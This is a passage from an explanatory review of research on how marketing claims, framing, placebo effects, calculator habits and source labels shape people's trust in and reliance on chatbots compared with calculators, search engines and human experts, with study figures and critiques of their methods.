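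The published comparisons of prompting style do not show that a flattering description makes people rely on a model more, because they do not separate the effect of the description from the effect of the model. Two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. People may send curt, repeated requests because a weak model keeps failing at the task. The differences in prompting style were also weaker or inconsistent on the other two tasks.

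The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no reliable effect. GPT-5 scored the submissions, and each step up to a stronger model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. The scores were noisy, however, so the study could have missed a small effect of the description. On a sample that people also rated, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' agreement with one another.

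After the three tasks, Morabito and colleagues repeated the questionnaires. Participants whose model had been undersold rated it higher than before, while those whose model had been oversold rated it lower. Ratings also fell slightly in the group given an accurate description. The researchers concluded that the gap between the groups narrowed but "did not fully close".

A lasting gap between the groups' ratings is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish one. The paper reports how much each group's ratings changed, but it gives no average ratings after use and no test of the difference that remained. It does show that ratings fell further when the description had been more flattering, but this would also happen if the gap had closed completely, because people who start with higher ratings have further to fall.

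Participants' sense of whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, with correlations of 0.47 for the change in usefulness ratings and 0.50 for the change in intelligence ratings. Growing confidence in their own ability to do the tasks with the model was also a good predictor, at 0.47 and 0.36. Their success on the tasks did not predict the change. The link with expectations is partly unsurprising, since people who say a model exceeded their expectations will rate it higher than before. The lack of a link with success is more informative, although noisy quality scores would hide a weak one. If this finding holds up, a newcomer who reads reviews of a chatbot learns partly how good it is and partly what the reviewers had been led to expect.

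None of the tasks asked participants to accept or reject a factual answer, so the experiment can't show whether overselling leads to over-reliance. Participants could also see whether a picture matched or a joke was funny. Someone asking about a drug interaction can't judge the answer that way, so an inflated expectation would probably last longer.

The results may not apply to ordinary users for several other reasons. Every participant had already completed more than 100 studies on Prolific and took part in only one session. The acronym task always came last, so its larger differences could be due to its open-ended format or to the time participants had already spent with the model. The best models in the experiment date from 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, whose mistakes are rarer and may be harder to notice.

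### Machines, tools and companions

Companies also suggest what kind of thing a chatbot is when they advertise it as a work tool or a companion. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of such presentations on 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge of AI. One group watched a short video explaining that language models are machines that predict the next word. A second group's video presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and a third group's as companions able to connect with people. A fourth group watched no video.

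Everyone then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference appeared for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video.

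People who watched the tool video rated their trust in the models' output at an average of 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who watched the companion video. The other two groups fell in between. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. A vendor that advertises its chatbot as a companion may therefore make it seem more human without making its answers seem more trustworthy.

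In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos also affected reliance. A new group of 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. Theta answered half the questions correctly, and half of its responses contradicted themselves. For example, one response included the claims that visitors can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the authorities have banned all diving there.

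| Video | Final answer agreed with Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on each figure is about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not a large one. Participants in every group followed Theta far too often for a system that was right half the time. They agreed with 79.7% of its wrong answers and 70.7% of its right ones, a difference that may also be due to chance. Because they didn't first answer on their own, some of this agreement reflects answers they would have given without help.

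The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who watched it agreed with 57.1% of these responses, compared with 62.3% across all groups. They agreed with consistent responses slightly more often than average. Knowing that a language model generates text word by word may have made them more likely to take a contradiction seriously. This didn't help them choose the right answer, since Theta's inconsistent responses were right as often as its consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction is still a good reason to check, because the two statements can't both be true.

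The second study also showed that experience can weaken part of people's impression of the models, at least when the system they use often contradicts itself. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities after working through eight questions with Theta gave them 5.41, while those who rated them beforehand gave 5.83. The tool group showed a similar drop.

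### When the AI does nothing

Researchers can isolate the effect of describing a system as AI by using that description for a system that contains no AI. The method comes from medicine, where patients sometimes feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

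In the second of two experiments, the researchers analysed results from 75 people who each attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. Participants expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, but they solved about 24 either way. Afterwards they still rated their performance with the AI more highly. People who expected the largest benefit did somewhat better with the AI than without it (a correlation of 0.28), but this doesn't prove that the expectation helped them.

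*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers labelled an ordinary computer mouse as AI-assisted. The label led people to expect to perform better, but it changed neither their actual performance nor the ratings they gave afterwards. Constant and obvious feedback from the mouse may have corrected the expectation quickly, whereas a chatbot that answers questions on unfamiliar subjects gives much less feedback.

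Negative descriptions of an AI system have surprisingly little effect on what users expect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told one group that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance, and another that it had worsened performance and raised stress. Participants then had to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. Both groups believed they did better with the AI, although there was none. On average, participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

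Participants actually did only slightly better when they believed the AI was on. They were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% when they believed it was off, and they answered seven thousandths of a second faster. These gains were unlikely to be chance, but they are too small to matter in practice. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

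To check that people hadn't simply ignored the negative description, Kloft and colleagues gave it to 90 people online and made about half of them pass a comprehension test before going on. This group no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Their general belief that AI helps outweighed an explicit statement that this one did harm.

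These experiments show that people can credit an AI with help it never gave. A chatbot user could make the same mistake after a conversation that felt productive but wasn't. The experiments don't measure over-reliance, because the sham systems gave no advice.

### Telling players that an AI is "superhuman"

*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied the effect of the word "superhuman", a stronger claim than any in the experiments so far. Participants played StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, against an AI of professional standard. Only some players learned that their opponent had superhuman abilities. Afterwards, players rated how much they trusted the AI, meaning how willing they were to play it again or learn from it.

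Most of the data came from players that a language model simulated from written profiles, and only 32 people took part. Among the human novices, average trust was 4.80 out of 5 when they knew the AI was superhuman and 3.50 when they did not. Experts also trusted it more when they knew (4.60 versus 3.25), but intermediate players trusted it less (3.00 versus 3.75). At all three skill levels, people who knew they were facing a superhuman AI thought the game was less fair.

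Participants were split across three skill levels and three versions of the experiment, so each of these averages comes from about three or four people, and the differences could easily be chance. The simulated players don't make up for the small numbers, because simulated novices rated the AI as fairer when told it was superhuman, while human novices rated it as less fair. An opponent is also a poor stand-in for an adviser, since trusting a superhuman opponent to provide a good game is different from believing what a chatbot says about a tax return.

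### When boasting backfires or does nothing

Strong claims can also put people off. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on advertising that presents AI as superior to people. The ads led some consumers to see AI as a threat to humanity, which lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more likely to boycott it. The reaction was strongest among people already anxious about AI, while those with little anxiety were neutral. Telling consumers that the AI was not conscious and was better only at particular tasks reduced these fears.

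Evidence from everyday advertising is similar but less direct. Williams (2025), in *AI-focused marketing risks eroding trust, says new research*, describes a study led by Hector Gonzalez Jimenez of ESCP Business School. The researchers analysed more than 8,600 social media posts from Amazon, Google and Apple and ran three experiments on 700 consumers. Companies that emphasised AI over human expertise got less engagement and trust.

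People can think less of a company and still trust its chatbot's answers. Someone may find the claim "better than humans" threatening because they believe it. They might avoid the product, which would be under-reliance if the product is good, but believe its answers when they do use it.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, examined how people react when they discover that a claim was false. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In every version, the insurer later paid less than the customer had hoped, and the customer learned whether it had used AI to calculate the coverage. Participants then rated the company from 1 to 7.

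| | Company used AI | Company did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company had said it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Company had said it did not | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Falsely claiming to use AI didn't change the company's rating, but falsely denying it lowered the rating by more than a point. The researchers suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, so being caught does little damage. Another possible explanation is that the rating had little room to fall further. Ratings in the table were low in every version that associated the company with AI, whether through its claims or its conduct, and the company already scored 2.49 after a disappointing payout. The experiment tested claims about whether a company used AI at all, so it doesn't show how people would react to finding that a chatbot was less expert than its maker had claimed.

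### Do claims change what people do?

The experiments suggest that claims change opinions more easily than behaviour. The companion video made language models seem more human but didn't lead people to accept more of Theta's answers. The puzzle-solvers expected an advantage from the AI and got none. Perhaps once people have an answer in front of them, they judge it on its own features and discount what they have heard about the system. In that case, advertising would influence which chatbot people choose and how often they open it, but have little effect on whether they believe a particular reply.

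A laboratory message may also be too weak to represent years of marketing. People in the no-video group had lived through almost three years of publicity about ChatGPT before they encountered Theta. Their 76% rate of agreement may already include the effect of that publicity, in which case the comparison between groups measures only the effect of one more short video. The letter-identification experiments support this reading, since people largely kept their existing faith in AI even when told directly that the system would hinder them. The landing pages may have been effective partly because they used famous names such as "GPT-5", which has a reputation that no researcher could create in a few minutes.

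The effect of a claim also depends on which outcome is measured. As Morabito and colleagues point out, someone who is given advice has to decide whether to accept it, and that decision determines whether the final answer is right. A claim that changes trust will therefore change results almost automatically. When a person writes a message with a chatbot, the chatbot produces a draft whatever the person thinks of it, so the message can be equally good with or without the claim. The lack of an effect on quality in Morabito and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about reliance on factual answers.

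Of these studies, only the Theta experiment counted how often people accepted factual answers from an AI, and its videos did not promise accuracy or expertise. More specific claims may have more influence. Morabito and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which both the accuracy figure people were given and the accuracy they observed affected their trust in a system.

On balance, the evidence shows that a short general message has little effect on whether people accept an answer. No experiment here was designed to test the effect of hearing for years that chatbots perform at expert level. A better test of that would follow new users for months, or compare people who had heard very different amounts about chatbots before trying one.

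None of these studies tests the phrase "PhD-level". Researchers could test it by telling some lay users that a chatbot has PhD-level expertise, telling others nothing about its ability, and showing both groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Before showing the answers, they would ask all the users how many out of 100 they expected to be right. They would then count how many right answers and how many wrong answers the users accepted.

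## Why people trust calculators and whether that trust carries over to chatbots

People's expectations of chatbots come partly from advertising and partly from experience with other machines that answer questions. Most people have used such machines for years, and they probably doubt the pocket calculator least. Someone who carries the habit of trusting calculators over to a chatbot will accept its answers with little thought, whatever its maker claims.

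### Where calculator errors come from

People have good reason to trust calculators, because a calculator does a narrow job by fixed rules and decades of use have exposed most faults in those rules. In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues divide work with such a tool into input, transformation and output, and point out that a calculator takes over only the transformation. Friends who split a restaurant bill still have to decide which amounts to add and what to divide by, but if they set up the sum correctly, the answer will be right.

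The remaining errors come mostly from the user. Sometimes the user types the wrong number. A woman born in 1942 would be 52 in 1994, but typing 1934 instead of 1942 into the subtraction gives 60. Users also choose the wrong operation. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) asked American undergraduates to simplify −5.25², which means the negative of 5.25 squared, or about −27.56. In one of their studies, only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most misread the problem and gave a positive answer after correctly multiplying 5.25 by 5.25 on a calculator.

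Suppose a person gets one in 20 mental subtractions wrong and mistypes one in 100, while the calculator makes an error once in a million. When the calculator's answer differs from the person's, the mental arithmetic is wrong about five times in six and the typing about one time in six. A calculator fault is too unlikely to consider. Retyping the calculation is the sensible check because it takes seconds and catches most typing mistakes.

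Users are justified in trusting a calculator's arithmetic almost completely, but they still have to notice when a typing mistake or the wrong operation has produced a nonsensical answer.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

LaCour and colleagues made an on-screen calculator display false results and tested how often people noticed. They ran three studies with 482 undergraduates, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. They cite two earlier works that used false calculators to see how far people who are good with numbers defer to the machine: a 1984 project by Robert Reys and others on teaching estimation, and a 1998 paper by Glasgow and Reys, *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students*.

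In the first study, 240 students worked through six problems with the calculator. It worked properly for half the students. For the other half, it added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth problems, after they had got used to using it. The third problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The fifth asked for the price of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766, and it showed 648 instead of 563.83. Some students read the problems as short stories, while others saw only the arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942.

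LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the right answer despite the display or typed the whole calculation more than once. Retyping was a good sign of doubt, because fewer than 2% of students with a working calculator did it on either problem. Among students with the faulty calculator, 20 of 94 showed suspicion about the grandmother's age and 8 of 109 about the credit hours. When the students could comment at the end, only 4 of the 120 reported any suspicion. In some groups the answer appeared after a four-second delay, meant to encourage students to make a rough estimate first, but the delay made no detectable difference.

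An error of 15% may have been too small to notice, so the researchers tried larger errors on 61 more people. Suspicion rose substantially only when they added 120%. They used that figure in a second study with 120 students, which made the grandmother's age 114. They also included two problems where the displayed answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. The calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem became suspicious.

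| Problem | Right answer | First study (15% added) | Second study (120% added) | Third study (120% added, with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 20 of 94 | 53 of 87 | 53 of 96 |
| Price per credit hour | 563.83 | 8 of 109 | 16 of 110 | 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | not asked | 42 of 72 | 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | not asked | 26 of 99 | 36 of 94 |

*Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (Times Higher Education, 2019) highlighted how many students had accepted 114 as a woman's age. But half the students in the second study saw 114 only as the answer to a subtraction problem, where it was wrong but not absurd. Students who read the problem in words were more likely to become suspicious in the second and third studies, but not reliably so in the first. When LaCour and colleagues analysed the three studies together, the larger error raised suspicion mainly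 among students who had read the story, whose knowledge of how long people live helped them more than their ability to subtract.

Students who scored higher on a separate test of numeracy, or skill with everyday mathematics, were also more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. They used the calculator just as often as the others, even for −9 × −7, so their advantage was in noticing bad answers, which is discrimination, rather than in relying on the machine less.

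In the third study, the researchers told 122 students that 12 of the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. These students did better on the numeracy test than those in the earlier studies, which suggests that they tried harder. But they were no more suspicious overall. Compared with the second study, suspicion rose on two of the four problems and fell on the other two. A small chance of winning $5 is a weak incentive, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the result doesn't rule out that high stakes would make a difference. It does suggest that trying harder is of limited help to people who lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer.

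Mark LaCour told Times Higher Education that today's students have had "less practice calculating simple problems by hand". The experiments don't test that explanation, since they include no older generation for comparison. They may also overstate how much the students believed the answers. Some could have noticed that an answer looked odd but entered it anyway, because they were earning course credit and getting the grandmother's age wrong had no consequences.

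### The belief that machines don't make mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in aviation and similar work. Operators overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they act on a wrong instruction from it. MITRE's *Failure to Launch* gives everyday examples from a journalist who collected eight cases of drivers following their GPS against their own intuition. One driver turned onto a flight of steps at a park entrance, and another drove into a body of water.

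Part of the bias comes from saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, which may be sensible if little depends on the label. They were also less likely to correct it if they had a favourable opinion of AI.

In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", meaning that they expect an automated system to perform almost perfectly and forgive it less readily once they have seen it fail. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that machines outperform people. Researchers who use the term often add that people regard machines as objective because machines have no emotions or interests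 of their own. *Machine heuristic* draws on three studies with 1,129 people to develop a questionnaire that measures the shortcut, and notes that the assumption has a long history.

Both beliefs suit calculators well, but people don't seem to extend them fully to AI. In February 2024, researchers showed 1,059 German adults the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more objective. The researchers had expected the opposite, which is what the machine heuristic implies. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, is named for a similar pattern, in which people trust AI support less than support from a human expert. Participants in that experiment still trusted the AI more than a human novice.

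Neither finding rules out automation bias with chatbots. A person can rate a chatbot below a professor and still accept nearly everything it produces, particularly when no professor is available. Such ratings can also change with how a system is described, since Chen and colleagues' machine and tool videos influenced attitudes towards language models.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

No study appears to have given the same people answers from a calculator, a chatbot and a human expert and compared how they respond. In the nearest equivalent to LaCour and colleagues' calculator experiments, high school seniors solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. That figure is not comparable with the calculator results, because the puzzles were different and the advice was wrong far more often.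 Other studies of whether trust carries over to chatbots have mostly compared them with search engines.

An experiment from January 2024 isolated the effect of the answers' text. In it, 199 Americans received three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopedia of an imaginary world. An "AI assistant" recommended an answer to each question. About half the participants saw text from an early version of ChatGPT, and the rest saw a passage that Google's search engine had picked out from a website. When the recommendation was meant to be wrong, both versions contained the same false detail. Participants gained five cents for a right answer, lost five for a wrong one, and could decline to answer.

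After the first question, average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.04 for the ChatGPT text and 4.99 for the Google passage. By the end, when everyone had learned of at least one wrong recommendation, trust had fallen to 3.39 and 3.53, respectively. Participants followed the two kinds of recommendation about equally often, and any differences could be due to chance.

The researchers concluded that people don't trust a language model's output more than other AI output. That conclusion is reasonable for the text alone, but the researchers didn't tell participants which system had produced it, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they know they are using ChatGPT, whose reputation may attract or repel them. The experiment also used only three questions, and 23% of participants admitted looking for outside information against the instructions.

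Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments in which people searched with either a chatbot-style tool or a traditional search engine. The chatbot group finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries, and enjoyed the experience more. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the chatbot was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

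The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2024 experiment, every participant saw exactly one answer per question, whether it came from ChatGPT or Google. A traditional search usually returns several pages, and a user who reads two may find that they disagree. People may therefore accept more errors from a chatbot because they see fewer alternatives, not because they trust it more.

*Trusting the Search* (2024), a study of health information, offers a more direct sign that trust carries over from other technology. It reports that people who trusted Google as a company or product also tended to trust the health information they found with it, while trust in ChatGPT's health information was associated with trust in technology generally. A new product has little reputation of its own, so people may judge it by the machines they already know. However, the participants were young and well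 educated, and general trust in technology may affect what people say more than what they do. In the experiment by Kopka and colleagues, such trust barely predicted whether people switched to an AI's advice.

University students also seem to want the same things from ChatGPT as from a good tool. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who considered it competent, consistent, clear and easy to use trusted it more, while seeing it as humanlike made no reliable difference. But *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted ChatGPT more when it seemed human, so it is still unclear whether seeming human increases trust.

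### What people think a chatbot does

Someone who thinks a chatbot retrieves stored answers has a reason to trust it like a reference book. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked people what an AI chatbot does when it responds. About 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

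The correct option is a simplification, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) studied users of Microsoft's Copilot, who most often pictured it as a search engine that summarises its results. The researchers called this "surprisingly close" to how it works. One participant compared an answer to the top five results on Google.

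However, these participants didn't treat Copilot like a calculator. They knew they should check its facts, and many planned to use the same search engines they thought it was using. So people can believe that a chatbot looks things up without trusting it blindly. That belief can still mislead them about what they are checking, since a second search may return the same page that Copilot summarised.

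### Where the comparison with a calculator helps

People in the technology industry have encouraged the comparison. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) recommended using chatbots to work on text that the user supplies, for example to summarise an essay or reword a letter, and pasting in any particular facts the result needed. The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025), who argues against the phrase in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has also used it to describe ChatGPT.

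The calculator comparison is helpful for the tasks Willison had in mind because the user provides the input, as with a calculator, and can check the output against it. Someone who pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks for the notice period can read the relevant clause to confirm the answer. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* reaches a similar but narrower conclusion, that the phrase discourages people from typing prompts as if they were search queries but gives them little idea of what to do instead.

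Altman and others also use the comparison to argue that schools once feared calculators and then adapted. Voinea and colleagues report that some teachers in the 1970s worried that children would be unable to count if the batteries died. Four later meta-analyses of calculators and other computer use in mathematics teaching found mostly positive effects on learning, but LaCour and colleagues cite newer studies that link calculator use to weaker mathematical skills. This debate is about whether a tool harms learning, and a tool could be good for education and still give answers that people ought to check.

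### Where it misleads

A calculator that multiplies 15 by 18 correctly will also multiply 15 by 19 correctly, so users can safely generalise from a few successes. Chatbots answer such a wide range of questions that success on one kind is weaker evidence about another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, found that people nevertheless form one overall expectation of an AI system that does several tasks. They were slow to revise it, and their reliance on the AI depended more on their beliefs than on its performance. The best models of late 2026 are reliable on so many subjects that a single high expectation will often be about right, but it doesn't help users identify the exceptions.

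Willison added to the original post that a chatbot can answer the same prompt slightly differently each time, while a calculator always gives the same answer. This difference matters less than it may seem, because often only the wording changes, and a repeated answer can still be wrong. The calculator in LaCour and colleagues' study gave the same false result however often the students retyped the problem. A real calculator's consistency is useful because its rules are also correct.

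A bigger problem is that a chatbot's errors can be harder to notice. A slip on a calculator often produces a figure of the wrong size. If a parent working out a child's painkiller dose types 150 × 18 instead of 15 × 18, the display shows 2,700 milligrams instead of 270, and a parent with a rough idea of a normal dose can spot the mistake. In the *Codex Seraphinianus* experiment, ChatGPT was asked for a convincing wrong answer about who wrote the book, which is by the Italian artist Luigi Serafini. It credited "renowned Italian artist and writer, Aldo Cataldi" and described Cataldi's intricate illustrations and invented script. The answer is coherent and most of its details about the book are true, so only a reader who knows the author or looks it up can tell that the name is wrong.

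The students LaCour and colleagues tested noticed errors when they knew something that made the answer implausible. Most people know roughly how long humans live, but few know the names of Italian surrealist artists. Lay users who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are therefore probably less able to notice errors than the least numerate students were with the calculator. Voinea and colleagues add that a calculator's bare number still needs interpreting, whereas a chatbot's polished answer seems complete. A chatbot can also take over all three stages they describe, by reframing the question, working out an answer and explaining what it means, which leaves the user fewer chances to spot a mistake.

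### When a chatbot uses a calculator

Many chatbots can now pass arithmetic to a calculator or write a short program to do it, which makes the arithmetic as reliable as a calculator's. But the chatbot still decides what to calculate, which is the step the students got wrong with −5.25². If it uses the adult dose per kilogram for a child, the answer will be wrong even though the multiplication is correct. Showing the calculation is more useful than giving only the result, because the user can at least compare the figures with the leaflet.

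Web search has a similar limit. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, with a card about how a model's own answer may not match what it finds online. Willison saw early search chatbots from Microsoft and Google add invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

The model must also use the tool when it needs to. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested several models on questions they could answer from their training and others they generally could not. Without search, the models correctly answered 98.5% to 99.5% of the first kind but only 19% to 39% of the second, largely because they often declined to answer. A user who wants the current price of a train ticket should therefore look for signs that the chatbot has searched and open the page it found, whereas someone using a calculator doesn't have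 to check that it has done the calculation.

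## How people weigh chatbot advice against a human expert's

People can rely on a calculator without knowing anything about who made it, but they usually want to know something about a doctor or lawyer because laypeople find professional advice hard to judge. People now ask chatbots many questions they used to take to these professionals, and researchers have compared how people respond to chatbots and to professionals.

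### What people look for in an expert

People judge an expert's competence and benevolence, meaning whether the expert knows the subject and will be honest with them. They infer competence from signs such as credentials, job titles and the expert's institution, according to research reviewed in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026). A medical licence is useful to patients because other doctors have already tested its holder. A chatbot may score higher on the same exams, but no professional body admits it or can expel it, and a title such as "AI nurse" comes from its developer.

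Patients also learn about a doctor's track record from their own visits and from neighbours. Regular chatbot users gain experience too, but they often don't find out whether an answer was right. Companies also replace models so often that some of a user's experience is with systems no longer in use. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask another doctor. Getting a second opinion from another chatbot is easier, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake.

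Professionals also have a reason to be careful because, unlike a chatbot, they can lose their careers through negligence. A lawyer, for example, can be sued or banned from practice.

Human experts have weaknesses too. Landrum and colleagues mention misdiagnosis, time pressure and patients who felt dismissed by a doctor. A chatbot may have an advantage with people who have had these experiences because it is not part of the medical profession.

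### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people choose between human and machine advice before ChatGPT existed. The machine advice usually came from an algorithm that turned data into a forecast or an estimate.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Participants chose whether to tie their bonus to an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

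Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals' reluctance to follow the algorithm's advice made them less accurate.

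The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make errors, whereas participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen any. Other researchers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues' work as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, which Logg and colleagues consider a misreading. A newcomer who has never caught a chatbot in a mistake is more like the participants in the appreciation experiments.

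*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, but that a task can be made to seem less so. In one of the tests, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it presented numerical data as the best way to choose a partner. Participants in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments preferred an algorithm's advice even about romantic attraction, perhaps because having to give a forecast made the task seem less subjective.

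Chatbots are harder to classify than these algorithms. They answer factual questions but also discuss break-ups and moral dilemmas, and they give reasons in ordinary language instead of just a number. Results from forecasting tasks may therefore not apply to them.

### The same advice under different labels

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers show everyone the same text and change only the label for who or what wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this in two studies with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. The label credited the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI.

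In the first study, people rated the advice as slightly more reliable when the label named a doctor rather than an AI, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "doctor" version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the "AI" version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The doctor's label also made the advice seem more empathetic, but no easier to understand. People rated advice credited to a doctor and an AI together no higher than advice credited to the AI alone.

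The second study, with a sample representative of the British population, also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. They were somewhat less willing when the label mentioned AI, but apparently about as interested in trying the service. When the researchers offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the doctor group.

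Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings an "anti-AI bias" because the words were identical. But lay readers usually can't tell whether the advice is right, so it is reasonable for them to consider its source. Someone who believes that doctors answer 95% of such questions correctly and chatbots 85% should trust the same paragraph more if a doctor wrote it. This is a mistake only if the real gap is smaller than the reader believes. When Reis and colleagues ran their studies, many well-informed people would have expected doctors to be more accurate. Since then, leading AI systems have outscored physicians on written cases, so the same discount is harder to justify for a question that includes all the relevant facts.

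The German experiment that credited the same sunscreen information to either a scientist or a chatbot produced a similar result. Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's 5.11. They rated the information itself 5.38 when it was credited to the scientist and 4.96 when it was credited to the chatbot. The chatbot's scores were still well above the midpoint of the scale. They had also been well above it in an earlier experiment, where adding a disclaimer barely changed them.

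Differences in perceived objectivity could statistically account for the whole gap in how credible people found the information. But perceived objectivity may not have caused the gap, because people who like a source tend to rate it highly on every question. Both sources seemed more objective when their answers appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when the whole text appeared at once.

*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether presenting an AI as a specialist closes the gap with human experts. Its 199 participants in Britain read a dialogue in which one character showed another an argument, for example in favour of an invented stomach medicine called Celunova. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, but they were labelled as coming from an AI, an AI trained on data from the relevant field, an average citizen or a professional. Participants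 rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second character was to be persuaded.

| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| Average citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| Expert AI | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |

In all three fields, the expert AI did not do reliably better than the plain AI, though with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points. More strikingly, on health questions an average citizen with no medical training was reliably more persuasive than an AI trained on medical data. But participants were predicting a character's reaction, and they may have expected the character to be more suspicious of AI than they were.

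### Advice that fits what people already believe

Landrum and colleagues compared the effect of the source with the effect of the advice. In July 2025 they asked 1,502 American adults to read health conversations with a licensed nurse, with an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or with ChatGPT. In one conversation, a patient trying to lower their cholesterol asked whether to eat eggs. In another, a patient with chest discomfort was considering going to the emergency room.

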